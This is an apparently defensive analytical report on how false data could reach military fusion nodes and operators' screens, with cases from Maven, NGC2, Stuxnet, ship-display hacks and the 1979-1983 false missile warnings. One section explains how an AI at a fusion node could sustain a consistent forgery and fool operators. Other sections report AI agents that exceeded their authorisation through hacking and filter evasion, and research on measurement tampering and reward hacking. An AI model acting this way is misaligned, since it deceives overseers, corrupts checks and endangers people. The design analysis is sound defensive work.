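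Maven's user base grew from about 50,000 people in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, a Pentagon official said at a conference covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Palantir's documentation, as quoted by CSIS, describes users as sharing "a live, synchronized view" of the battlespace. If so, two headquarters seeing the same track on Maven is no evidence that the track is genuine.

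People on the ground can contradict a false picture, but their reports may go through the same platform. The Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for situation reports with a Maven application, as Terrill mentions. An auditor should find out whether a marine who sees an empty sky can report it another way.

US Northern Command, which defends the United States, is also moving to Maven to share live data with other commands, according to Aviation Week's *NORTHCOM Transitioning To Maven Data-Sharing Platform*. NORAD's missile warnings don't necessarily pass through Maven, even though the same commander heads both NORAD and Northern Command.

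### The army's security memo on NGC2

The US Army is building its own system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). It combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors in one battlefield interface, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). The defence company Anduril leads work on the common data layer, which stores data and passes it between applications, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026).

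*Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, describes a memo on the prototype's security written on 5 September 2025 by Gabriele Chiulli, the army official responsible for authorising it. According to the memo, any authorised user could reach all applications and data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what users did. It also hosted outside companies' applications that the army had not assessed for security. One had 25 serious vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 still to be assessed. Chiulli concluded that the army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an adversary could gain lasting, undetected access.

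Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already addressed the concerns. A Palantir spokesperson said the army had found no vulnerabilities in Palantir's platform. Leonel Garciga, the army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process that helped the army find and reduce such risks. Collins (2025) reported in the trade outlet Executive Gov that the army had resolved the risks.

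These replies are plausible because prototypes change quickly, but they all come from organisations with a stake in the programme. The memo did not allege that anyone had altered data. Its most important finding for the design of cross-checks is the missing log, because without a record of who changed a track, investigators may be unable to trace a false one even after someone notices it.

There were signs of improvement by August 2026. Army officials told Axios that every application now undergoes code scans and technical reviews before it enters the system. During testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and quarantined it automatically. Such tools may still miss an application that behaves normally but supplies false data.

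Some soldiers at the same exercise kept maps on whiteboards as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets. A whiteboard map can be a useful check on a fusion node if soldiers fill it in from radio calls, but not if they copy it from the tablet.

Maven and NGC2 may not be independent of each other either. Palantir's Foundry software is NGC2's cloud data layer, according to ExecutiveGov, and Palantir has written that its platform powers Maven. Anyone who plans to check one system against the other should include Palantir's software and its updates in the dependency map.

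The military's other shared data stores have had problems too. The DoW Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW’s Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) examined the controls on data passing into and out of a large Pentagon repository, which is not a sensor system. Ten of the audit's recommendations remained unresolved because the responsible official disagreed with them or did not fully address them.

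### Two errors from the Iran war

The following two cases show how far a false conclusion can spread once it has the form of a normal intelligence product, though neither involved a forger.

In spring 2026, a special operations command analyst asked an AI chatbot about a Chinese cargo ship's manifest. US Special Operations Command Pacific had supplied intelligence on the manifest. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined intercepted signals with public information and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.

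Commanders treated the report as accurate. Military aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined it more closely, found that AI had produced its contents and called off the operation, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

All these details come from CNN, which relied on four anonymous sources. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), one of the sources called the intelligence report "entirely false". Central Command did not immediately comment.

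If CNN's sources are right, the chatbot accidentally did what a forger who controls only the combined track would do. It produced a false conclusion that seemed to rest on two kinds of evidence, but left the evidence itself unchanged. The officials could expose the error by checking the evidence behind the report. They might have failed if they could only have read the original intercepts by asking the same chatbot.

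The other error had far worse consequences. In February 2026, an American missile struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed 165 people. Santoro (2026) writes in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* that a preliminary military investigation found that a targeting database had wrongly listed the school as a military facility for at least a decade. He argues that a person who consulted the database would have reached the same conclusion as a machine. Asking several people or programs to check the target would have achieved little if they all used that database.

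The military had a note identifying the building as a school, but it was in a tool with no link to the target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A platform that showed the note beside the database entry might have prevented the strike. Connecting the systems this way helps catch ordinary errors because more people see the contradiction, but it also lets a forger remove the contradiction from one place. A designer can avoid that risk and keep much of the benefit by storing the original records where the platform can read them but not change them.

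Bresnick and Probasco similarly argue that AI systems that support military decisions become more useful and more exposed as they hold more data.

### What an AI at the node would add

AI models already work inside such platforms. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through Maven during the Iran war. According to CSIS, Palantir has also shown how AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, could read detections from drone sensors in Maven and recommend what to do next.

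An AI running the fusion node has valid credentials, so it doesn't have to break in. Its access may also be hard to withdraw. The Trump administration barred Anthropic from federal contracts in February 2026 after the company refused to loosen restrictions on how the military could use its models. In October, the military was reportedly still struggling to remove Claude from mission-critical systems (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). The dispute was over a contract, with no suggestion that the model had falsified anything, but the difficulty of removing it shows that an operator who began to distrust an AI at the node might not be able to switch it off the same day.

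An AI running the fusion node could handle unexpected questions, which an ordinary program cannot easily do. Its speed matters less, because an ordinary program can also calculate consistent false readings for two radars and a camera every few seconds. If an operator asked why the camera's direct readout was empty, the AI could answer that there was haze in that direction and cite a genuine weather report. It could also learn from the message traffic which radar is down for maintenance that night and which officer usually telephones the radar site. A human forger would need a team to follow all those channels at once.

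Several nodes may also use the same model. Two copies that receive the same data will tend to make the same mistake, so a second command's AI adds little assurance when it accepts the same track. Copies might also support each other's falsifications without communicating, because the same model tends to do the same thing in the same situation.

According to CSIS, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, acknowledged that his department had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and said it would never be again. Using several vendors should help, but their systems may still make the same errors, because Ron and colleagues found that programs written by different companies' AI agents often failed on the same inputs.

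### Agents that went beyond their instructions

An AI that could misuse such a position would not necessarily do so, but several reports from 2026 describe AI agents that exceeded their authorisation.

The largest incident took place in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

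Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

In September, the UK AI Security Institute reported on simulated pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with the safeguards against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested software supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope of its task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs. Also in September, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot.

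None of these incidents involved falsified data from the sensors of a weapon or surveillance system. Military analysts cite no newer public case of an AI falsifying such data. When Bresnick and Probasco wrote about corrupted military data in November 2026, their example was the Chinese ship incident, which was an error.

The incidents are still relevant to a designer who might assume that agents will stay separate because someone intended them to, or that an AI will confine itself to its assigned task. At Hugging Face the agents did not stay separate, so two nodes that run AI agents should count as independent only if there is no channel between them. The supply-chain result is particularly worrying for sensors that share an update server.

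These reports support only limited conclusions. Most of the agents had been told to hack something, and the most dramatic behaviour came from tests with weak boundaries or disabled safeguards. Breaking into a computer is also different from maintaining a false picture in front of trained operators.

### When several measurements agree on a false success

An AI could falsify sensor data without wanting to deceive a military. Developers often train models by rewarding them when measurements indicate success. In measurement tampering, an AI manipulates several measurements so that they all indicate success even though it has not succeeded.

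An AI at a fusion node might be rewarded for keeping the residuals small. Its designers want it to resolve conflicts between sensors by finding the right explanation, but it can also shrink the residuals by discarding the report that disagrees or adjusting a sensor's reading to fit the track. If training rewards these shortcuts often enough, agreement in the node's output will be poor evidence of what is in the sky.

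In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center analysed the general problem through a thought experiment in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault and people judge its success through a camera. The AI might protect the diamond or put a picture of it in front of the camera. Adding more sensors makes tampering harder, but a capable enough AI could tamper with all of them.

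The residual test fails here for the same reason as before. If the AI changes every reading to what it would be if the diamond were safe, the readings contain no trace of the theft. But the AI needs some representation of what it is doing to produce those readings, so the researchers asked whether people could train it to report what it knows.

The obvious method is to ask the AI questions to which people already know the answers, and reward it for correct ones. But the AI could earn the same reward either by reporting what it knows about the diamond or by predicting what a person looking at the sensor data would believe. These answers differ only when the person has been fooled, and those cases are missing from the training data because nobody could label them correctly. The report proposes several ways to favour the honest answer and finds a possible counterexample to each.

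*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests part of this problem experimentally. It uses four datasets of text examples, and each example comes with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. A detection method can learn from trusted examples, whose measurements are known to be right. It must then tell real successes from tampered measurements in other examples where every measurement is positive. The best methods, which draw on what a language model has learned internally, beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best achievable performance.

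In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) train a model to find several explanations that all fit the trusted examples but disagree on new ones. The method did about as well as earlier ones on the 2023 benchmark without using the untrusted measurements. The researchers call this an early application, and short texts are very different from radar data, so none of these detectors is ready to guard a fusion node.

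An AI model has already tampered with the measurements of its own work. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to write a faster program, sometimes submitted one that looked up the scorer's answer and returned it. The program also disabled a step that the timer needed to measure the calculation properly. It therefore passed the tests for both correctness and speed, although the model had not done the work.

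*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) suggests that a habit of cheating can spread to other behaviour. The researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. After it had learned to cheat, they asked it to help write a program for detecting cheating, and it sabotaged the work in 12% of attempts. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour.

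The researchers had deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so the 12% is not an estimate for a deployed system. More importantly, the result suggests that an AI that has learned to falsify measurements may also weaken the tool that checks them. That is a good reason not to let the AI at a fusion node write or maintain its own cross-checks.

### The case for doubting that one AI could control the picture

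No single fusion node gives the whole military its picture of events. The United States keeps its unclassified, secret and more highly classified networks apart, and Maven users can get accounts only on the networks they have permission to use. Many weapons also have their own sensors. An air defence battery that receives a false track from headquarters will usually search for the aircraft with its own radar before firing, and an intruder in Maven cannot create an echo on that radar.

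Even the people trying to connect these systems have found it difficult. DoD Inspector General (2025) found that the architecture for linking US commands to partner countries' networks had no clearly defined standards for when it would be fully operational. DefenseScoop reports that at the army's 2026 exercise, NGC2 hardware overheated and equipment lost its connection fairly often. A forger would have to keep false data consistent across these unreliably connected systems.

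Allies are a further obstacle because they have their own radars, satellites and analysts, and would wonder why only the Americans could see an attack.

The sceptic's last argument is that the AI may not have permission to create tracks. In most published descriptions of Maven, the AI labels images, summarises documents and makes recommendations, and people review the results. An AI that can read the track database but not write to it can at most describe a track that does not exist, and an operator can compare the description with the map.

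These arguments are strong, but some of the separation they depend on is shrinking. The army's III Armored Corps is the first unit to give up an older network for NGC2 (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). The army tentatively plans to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of the 2032 fiscal year and to retire some older systems, according to MeriTalk's report on a Government Accountability Office study. Every US combatant command already uses Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Some NATO allies use it too, and an ally's confirmation is worth less if it comes from the same platform.

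Permissions can also differ in practice from what the designers intended. In the NGC2 prototype, any authorised user could reach every application, and an AI agent acting for a user may inherit that user's access. An AI that can only write summaries can still do harm if commanders read only the summary, as they did at first with the Chinese ship.

In real networks, tracks drop out and reports arrive late every day. This makes a perfectly consistent forgery harder to produce, but it also gives operators less reason to investigate one more discrepancy.

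The sceptic is probably right that a large invented attack would be exposed. Too many people in too many countries would see no sign of it, and an AI that controlled one platform could not silence them. False data about one ship or one building could be harder to expose, because few people outside the platform may have any data on it. In both errors from the Iran war, a single false report or database entry was enough to start an operation. An auditor should therefore pick a particular decision, such as whether to fire on one track, and find out who could stop it and whether any of them would see data that had not passed through the node.

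## False data at the operator's display

A view that bypasses the fusion node is useful only if the screen shows it correctly. An intruder who alters the display software can show the operator a false picture even when the sensors, datalinks and fusion node work properly.

When false data enters at the display, automated checks upstream detect nothing wrong because they examine correct data and finish before the display software draws anything. The residuals are small, the radar site's log matches the node's input, and every signature is valid. If an operator asks about a strange aircraft, a technician may find that the whole system passes its tests and conclude that the operator misread the screen.

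### What the forger has to keep consistent

To show the false aircraft from the earlier example, a forger at the display only has to move a symbol west across the map at 200 metres per second. The difficulty comes when the operator responds to it. Suppose the screen labels the false aircraft track 4071, and the operator orders a missile battery to engage it. The order goes to the fusion node, which has no track 4071 and sends back an error. The forger can keep the error off the screen, but the node has already received the order. A designer can therefore have the node raise an alarm in another room whenever a console refers to a track that doesn't exist. (The alarm should ignore tracks that the node dropped in the last few seconds, or ordinary delays will set it off.)

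This alarm won't expose a hidden aircraft, because the operator sends no orders about it.

A false label may be more dangerous than a false symbol. If altered display software marks a real airliner as hostile, the track exists, so the missile battery receives the airliner's true position. One safeguard is to include in each order the identity that the operator saw. An order to fire on a "hostile" track then conflicts with the node's record of a civilian one. If the altered software changes "hostile" to "civilian" in the order, the node should refuse to pass it on because it targets a civilian aircraft. The safeguard fails if operators can reclassify aircraft from the same console, since the altered software could send the reclassification in the operator's name.

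### One screen, many screens and a separate screen

If an intruder has altered only one console, its operator can expose the false data by comparing the display with a colleague's. But consoles in a command post usually run the same software, and an intruder who reaches the update server may alter them all, in which case matching displays are weak evidence that the data is real. In November 1979, displays at several American command posts showed the same false missile attack.

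A screen with separate software still shows the correct picture when all the ordinary consoles show a false one, provided its feed is accurate. The table shows what an operator would find by comparing a suspect console with each alternative, assuming that the intruder has not altered the separate screen.

| Compared with | One console altered | All ordinary consoles altered | All ordinary consoles and the node altered |
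|---|---|---|---|
| Another ordinary console | Exposes the forgery | Same false picture | Same false picture |
| Separate software, fed by the node | Exposes the forgery | Exposes the forgery | Same false picture |
| Separate software, fed by a sensor | Exposes the forgery | Exposes the forgery | Exposes it if the sensor covers the spot |

An intruder may also alter only some consoles. Suppose three of ten show false data. An operator at one of the three who asks a random colleague has a 2 in 9 chance of picking someone whose console is also altered. If the operator asks two colleagues, the chance that both have altered consoles is 1 in 36. Asking colleagues therefore works well, provided the intruder altered the consoles one by one.

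Untampered consoles can also show different tracks, because operators hide some kinds of track to reduce clutter. A colleague who can't see an aircraft may have filtered it out. The operator can avoid this confusion by reading out the track number and asking the colleague to search for it.

A second display program from another company isn't fully separate from the first if both run on the same operating system under the same administrator account. A large wall screen often copies the image from one console, including any false data shown there. The auditor should trace the second screen's cable as well as check who wrote its software.

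### A false position on a ship's chart

Naval Dome, an Israeli company that sells cyber protection for ships, demonstrated attacks on ships' displays in 2017. The systems' manufacturers and owners permitted and supervised the tests, according to Seatrade Maritime's *Naval Dome exposes vessel operational vulnerabilities to cyber attack*. The team broke into the electronic chart display by emailing the captain's computer, and designed the attack to shift the ship's reported position during a night passage through a narrow canal. The company's technology chief, Asaf Shefi, told Maritime Professional that the display "looked normal" although the ship's real situation was completely different.

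The attack also altered the depth information to match the false position. An officer who checked the position against the depth on that screen would have been comparing two values that the attacker controlled. A depth sounder with its own dial would have been a better check, as would the view from the bridge, though less so at night.

In a second attack, the team falsified the ship's radar display through a network switch. This appears to be the test that Longo and colleagues mention, in which the attackers deleted radar targets from the screen.

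Naval Dome ran the tests, described the results and sells a remedy, so its account is better evidence that such attacks are possible than of how easily they would fool a crew. Lund, Hareide and Jøsok, researchers from Norwegian defence colleges and universities with no product to sell, built a similar proof-of-concept attack on an integrated navigation system and its chart display, and demonstrated it on a vessel.

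### Stuxnet and the 21-second recording

The best-known case of operators receiving false normal readings is Stuxnet, malware designed to damage the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs how it worked from the code and from information about the plant. Stuxnet falsified readings in the industrial controllers, the small computers that read the sensors and operate the valves, rather than in the display software. The screens therefore accurately showed the false values the controllers sent them.

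An early version, which someone uploaded to a virus-scanning site in 2007, raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. Each infected controller managed up to six cascades (groups of connected centrifuges), with 984 machines in all. The malicious code waited for particular conditions in the plant, then recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop throughout the attack.

The recording reached the control-room screens, any software that would have raised an alarm, and the plant's own control program. That program kept running, but its commands no longer affected the valves. Meanwhile, the malicious code closed valves at both ends of each cascade, so gas kept flowing in but could not get out.

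To guard against high pressure, each stage of a cascade at the plant had an exhaust valve with its own small pressure controller, which should have opened the valve when the pressure rose. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that Stuxnet changed the calibration of these pressure controllers so that they treated any pressure as normal. They appeared to be a separate safeguard, but the main controller could reconfigure them.

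A second screen with different software would not have helped the operators, because it would have shown the same 21 seconds of data. A gauge wired directly to a pressure sensor probably would have helped, because the attack changed how the controllers interpreted the sensors' signals but left the signals themselves unchanged.

A program that compared new readings with stored ones could also have caught the loop. Suppose the last digit of a pressure reading varies randomly among three values, and the system takes one reading a second. The chance that 21 readings in a row repeat the previous 21 is 1 in 3²¹, or about 1 in 10 billion. Such a program would need little computing power, but a forger could defeat it by adding fresh noise to the recording.

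### What the staff at Natanz could still have noticed

The version of Stuxnet that changed the centrifuges' speed did not replay recorded values while doing so, though many accounts say it did. That version appeared in 2009 and was much simpler, as Langner explains. It ran the rotors at 84,600 revolutions per minute, instead of the normal 63,000, for 15 minutes. About a month later, it slowed them to 120 and brought them back up to speed, which took 50 minutes in all.

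During these attacks, the malicious code suspended the plant's control program, which normally updated the speed values in the controller's memory. Any screen that displayed the speeds would have kept showing the last values from before the attack. Since the speed is normally constant, frozen values would have looked right. (Langner could not establish whether the plant displayed the speeds in this way.)

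The staff could have heard the attack slow at least 164 centrifuges almost to a stop and speed them up again, although people in the hall usually wore protective headsets. Engineers could have used the diagnostic tools in their programming software to discover that something was blocking the control program for up to an hour. If the plant used the Siemens monitoring software that Stuxnet infected, anyone who examined the network traffic would also have seen the software query the controllers every five seconds for data that had no legitimate purpose.

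Engineers at Natanz also saw centrifuges break. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* reports that at least 11 cascades in one part of the plant suffered a major problem between November 2009 and late January 2010. But these centrifuges already failed at rates of up to 10% a year. The plant's monitoring screen showed each disconnected centrifuge as a grey dot, and grey dots were common enough to appear in official press photographs. Engineers who saw more breakages therefore had no particular reason to suspect the readings.

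Langner cautions that nobody has established how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems at the plant could have had another cause. The code is good evidence of what the attackers intended operators to see but much weaker evidence of how long the deception worked.

### Testers who could see the operators' screens

Stuxnet required detailed knowledge of one plant, but teams testing American weapons have often needed much less to reach an operator's screen. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined reports of tests conducted between 2012 and 2017 on weapon systems under development. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), it reported that nearly all the major programmes tested had vulnerabilities that could affect their missions.

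In one case, the testers took over the operators' terminals. They could see live what the operators saw, manipulate the system, and watch how the operators reacted. Another team made a message appear on users' terminals telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Several teams could copy, change or delete data. In one test, two people gained access within an hour and had full control within a day.

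None of the tests GAO describes involved secretly showing operators a false picture of a battle. But a live view of the operators' screens would be very useful to someone trying to do that. A forger could watch an operator hesitate over a false track or open a second window to check it, and adjust the forgery in response.

The operators often had evidence of an intrusion and didn't use it. One test team went undetected for several weeks, and another was not discovered even though it was deliberately "noisy". When a team rebooted a system, its operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. One system correctly detected the testers, but its warning light was always red, so the operators had stopped paying attention to it. Several systems logged the testers' activity, but the operators did not review the logs.

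Some programme officials objected that testers had received more information and access than a real adversary would have. The testing organisations and the National Security Agency rejected this, because adversaries don't face the testers' limits on time and money. Most tests lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. GAO notes that developers may fix these weaknesses before a system enters service, so its findings don't necessarily describe weapons now in use.

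GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found that programmes were doing more security testing during development than before. It also found that three of the five programmes whose contracts it reviewed had no cybersecurity requirements in them when the government awarded them. One of the five programmes was a radar, according to Defense Daily. The army published guidance on the problem in 2022. The navy told GAO in May 2026 that it expected to finish its own by the end of the 2028 fiscal year.

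In May 2025, the defence secretary ordered staff cuts at the Pentagon's operational test office, which oversees such testing. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that civilian posts in the office's Cyber Assessment Program fell from 10 to 5 within a month and had recovered to 9 by January 2026. The number of weapons programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, for several reasons. GAO reported in June 2026 that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

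### Whether operators use the checks they have

An independent screen exposes a forgery only if the operator looks at it and takes it seriously. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of checking other available information. It can cause omission errors, in which a person misses something because the computer did not report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the computer's wrong advice although other information contradicts it. A forger relies on omission errors to hide a real aircraft and on commission errors to make an operator accept an invented one.

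Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 student volunteers fly a basic flight simulator in an experiment described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Half had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and told them when to act, and the rest had only the instruments. The instruments were always right, but the aid sometimes made mistakes.

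The researchers' 1999 paper reports that students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the events that the aid would have missed, while students with the aid responded to only 59%. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students took it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments in front of them showed that it was wrong.

Those figures come from students on a simple task, and trained operators may do better. But Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots used to computerised cockpits also made both kinds of error. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other information, and made fewer errors. However, the researchers' attempt to make pilots accountable during the experiment had no significant effect. Careful pilots may simply feel more accountable, so telling operators that they are responsible may achieve little.

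The pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming information that had never been there. After an incident, an operator may sincerely report that the second screen agreed with the first even if it didn't, so investigators need a recording of what each screen showed.

Adding a second person at the same screen may not help much either. In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, two-person crews made about as many of these errors as people working alone.

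A short calculation shows how much the operator's habits matter. Let u be the chance that an operator checks the second screen and acts on what it shows, and k the chance that the intruder controls that screen as well. A forgery on the first screen then goes unexposed with probability

1 − u(1 − k).

Suppose k, the probability that the attacker also compromises the second screen, is 0.001. If u, the probability that the operator consults that screen, is 0.59, the response rate of the students with the aid, the forgery succeeds 41% of the time. Making the second screen ten times harder to compromise leaves that figure at 41%, while raising u to 0.97 reduces it to 3%. These values of u are only illustrations, because the experiment did not measure how often people consult a second screen. Still, once a second screen is reasonably secure, money is probably better spent on getting operators to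 use it than on securing it further.

In practice, u probably falls over time, because an operator who has compared two screens a thousand times without finding a difference has learned that the comparison is a waste of effort. The permanently red warning light in GAO's report had a similar effect, because the operators had learned that it gave them no information.

### The NATO exercise

In a NATO experiment in late 2025, experienced military planners worked through a fictional conflict in which some of the material was fabricated, including a video of a news report. According to Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness*, the planners repeatedly ignored accurate reports in favour of this video and ordered military action because of it.

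The account comes from Reality Defender, which made the fake material. The company sells deepfake-detection software and concludes that the armed forces urgently need it. As relayed by Biometric Update, the account doesn't include the number of planners or how many of them believed the video. It also doesn't mention a comparison group that received the same reports without the video, so there is no way to know what the planners would have ordered if they hadn't seen it.

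The setting could also have influenced the result. Organisers of military exercises often use mock news reports to tell participants what has happened in the scenario. Planners who saw a news video may have assumed they were supposed to react to it, an assumption they would not make in a real crisis.

The claim is consistent with research on automation bias but adds little to that research without numbers. It also gives limited support to the company's proposed solution. The planners already had accurate reports that contradicted the video and, by the company's account, did not use them. A detector that labelled each video real or fake might help, but it would be another automated aid, and a planner who trusted it too much would accept any forgery it missed.

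## The false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Between October 1979 and September 1983, American and Soviet warning systems reported several nuclear attacks that were not happening. Nobody had forged the false data, which entered the systems at different points. Declassified documents show what the American command posts saw, how they recognised the errors and what their forces did in the meantime. The alarms therefore show how well comparisons between sensors can work when operators have only minutes to make them.

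### Which command posts could see the sensors

Four American command posts watched for missiles: the NORAD post in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) post in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon, and a reserve centre in Maryland. SAC controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the system used satellites to detect the heat of a missile's motor, and then radars to track the missile. NORAD's computers, the fusion node, analysed the data and sent the results to the other three command posts.

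The satellites and Pave Paws, a radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles, also sent their data directly to all four command posts. All the other radars sent data only to NORAD. An officer at SAC could therefore read some sensors directly but had to rely on NORAD for the rest.

Minor alarms were routine. In the eighteen months to June 1980, duty officers held 147 conferences, about one every four days, on detected objects that might have threatened North America. Only four alarms in 1979 and 1980 led to a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior officers. The next step was a missile attack conference with the president, which had never taken place.

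The table summarises the five main false alarms.

| Alarm | Entry point | Evidence against it | Time taken | Forces that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | Sensor (a radar) | No second radar confirmed it | A few minutes | None recorded |
| 9 November 1979 | Fusion node | Satellites and radars detected nothing | 6 to 8 minutes | Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off |
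| 3 June 1980 | Datalink from the fusion node | Sensors detected nothing, and displays differed | 32 minutes to end the conference | Bomber crews started engines, and the Pacific airborne command post took off |
| 6 June 1980 | Datalink from the fusion node | Sensors detected nothing, and displays differed | 17 minutes to end SAC's alert | Bomber crews started engines |
| 26 September 1983 | Sensor (a Soviet satellite) | It showed only five missiles | About 5 minutes | None recorded |

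### One radar in Oregon

At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. A radar at Mt. Hebo in Oregon had reported a submarine-launched missile that would land in the sea 150 nautical miles off the coast. In a memo written that day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), he described hearing NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

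That phrase described the equipment, and working equipment can still give a false warning. A few weeks earlier, another radar had reported a track with high confidence. The track was accurate, but the object was space debris falling out of orbit.

The duty officer at the Pentagon considered bringing Brzezinski and the defence secretary into the call. He decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

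Two days after the alarm, Odom wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) that there was no evidence of a malfunction, and that further investigation had made a falling Soviet space object look less likely as the cause. Hart and Goldwater nevertheless attributed the alarm to a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. If they were right, the radar detected a real object and its software misidentified it.

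### Five missiles over the Soviet Union

The Soviet alarm also began at a sensor, but the operators had less data to check it against. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a satellite warning centre south of Moscow when the system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Soviet ground radars could not detect missiles until they rose above the horizon, several minutes later.

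Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm without waiting for the radars. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) quotes his reasoning that people don't start a war "with only five missiles". He told the Washington Post in 1999 that he had decided after about five minutes. Investigators later concluded that the satellite had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as the heat of rocket motors.

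Petrov's reasoning was sensible, but it would not reliably expose a forgery, because a forger could invent more missiles. By the same logic, the much larger false attack that American officers saw in 1979 was more believable. Petrov later said that he had been far from certain. Most of what is publicly known about his decision comes from interviews he gave years afterwards, whereas officials recorded the American alarms within days.

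Genuine sensor data can also cause a false alarm, as it does with a decoy, when sensors detect a real missile that is not part of an attack. On the night of 14 March 1980, Soviet submarines launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980). The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once officers had established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. By then SAC had changed its readiness and the president's airborne command post had begun to roll. In January 1995, Russian radars detected a large weather rocket launched off Norway that resembled the start of an American attack, and President Yeltsin said he had activated his mobile nuclear command system.

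### The same attack on several screens

On 9 November 1979, data simulating a Soviet attack entered the NORAD Computer System, which processed missile warnings. The screens showed 1,400 missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Because NORAD's computers also sent data to the other command posts, the simulated attack appeared at SAC and the Pentagon too.

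Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that several headquarters could see the warning, so it did not look like a local glitch. But they were all receiving the same report.

The direct readouts exposed the error, as Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained to Carter in a memo attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). The NORAD display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the radars were working normally and had detected none. The satellites were also working and showed no launches. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed such inconsistencies within 60 seconds.

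Brown wrote that they had conclusively judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes and says the test data ran for only three. The six- and eight-minute figures may refer to different moments, such as the conference's conclusion and NORAD's formal assessment.

Despite early doubts, ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, though he was not aboard. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had increased their alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their aircraft. Brown's account is probably the better evidence because he wrote within days and had access to the records, although he was also defending his own department.

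### The story of the wrong tape

The popular account of the November alarm is that someone loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. The Pentagon gave the press this explanation in briefings at the time, and Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, repeated it in his 1996 memoir. UPI (2019) similarly describes NORAD's systems as having treated a launch drill as a real attack.

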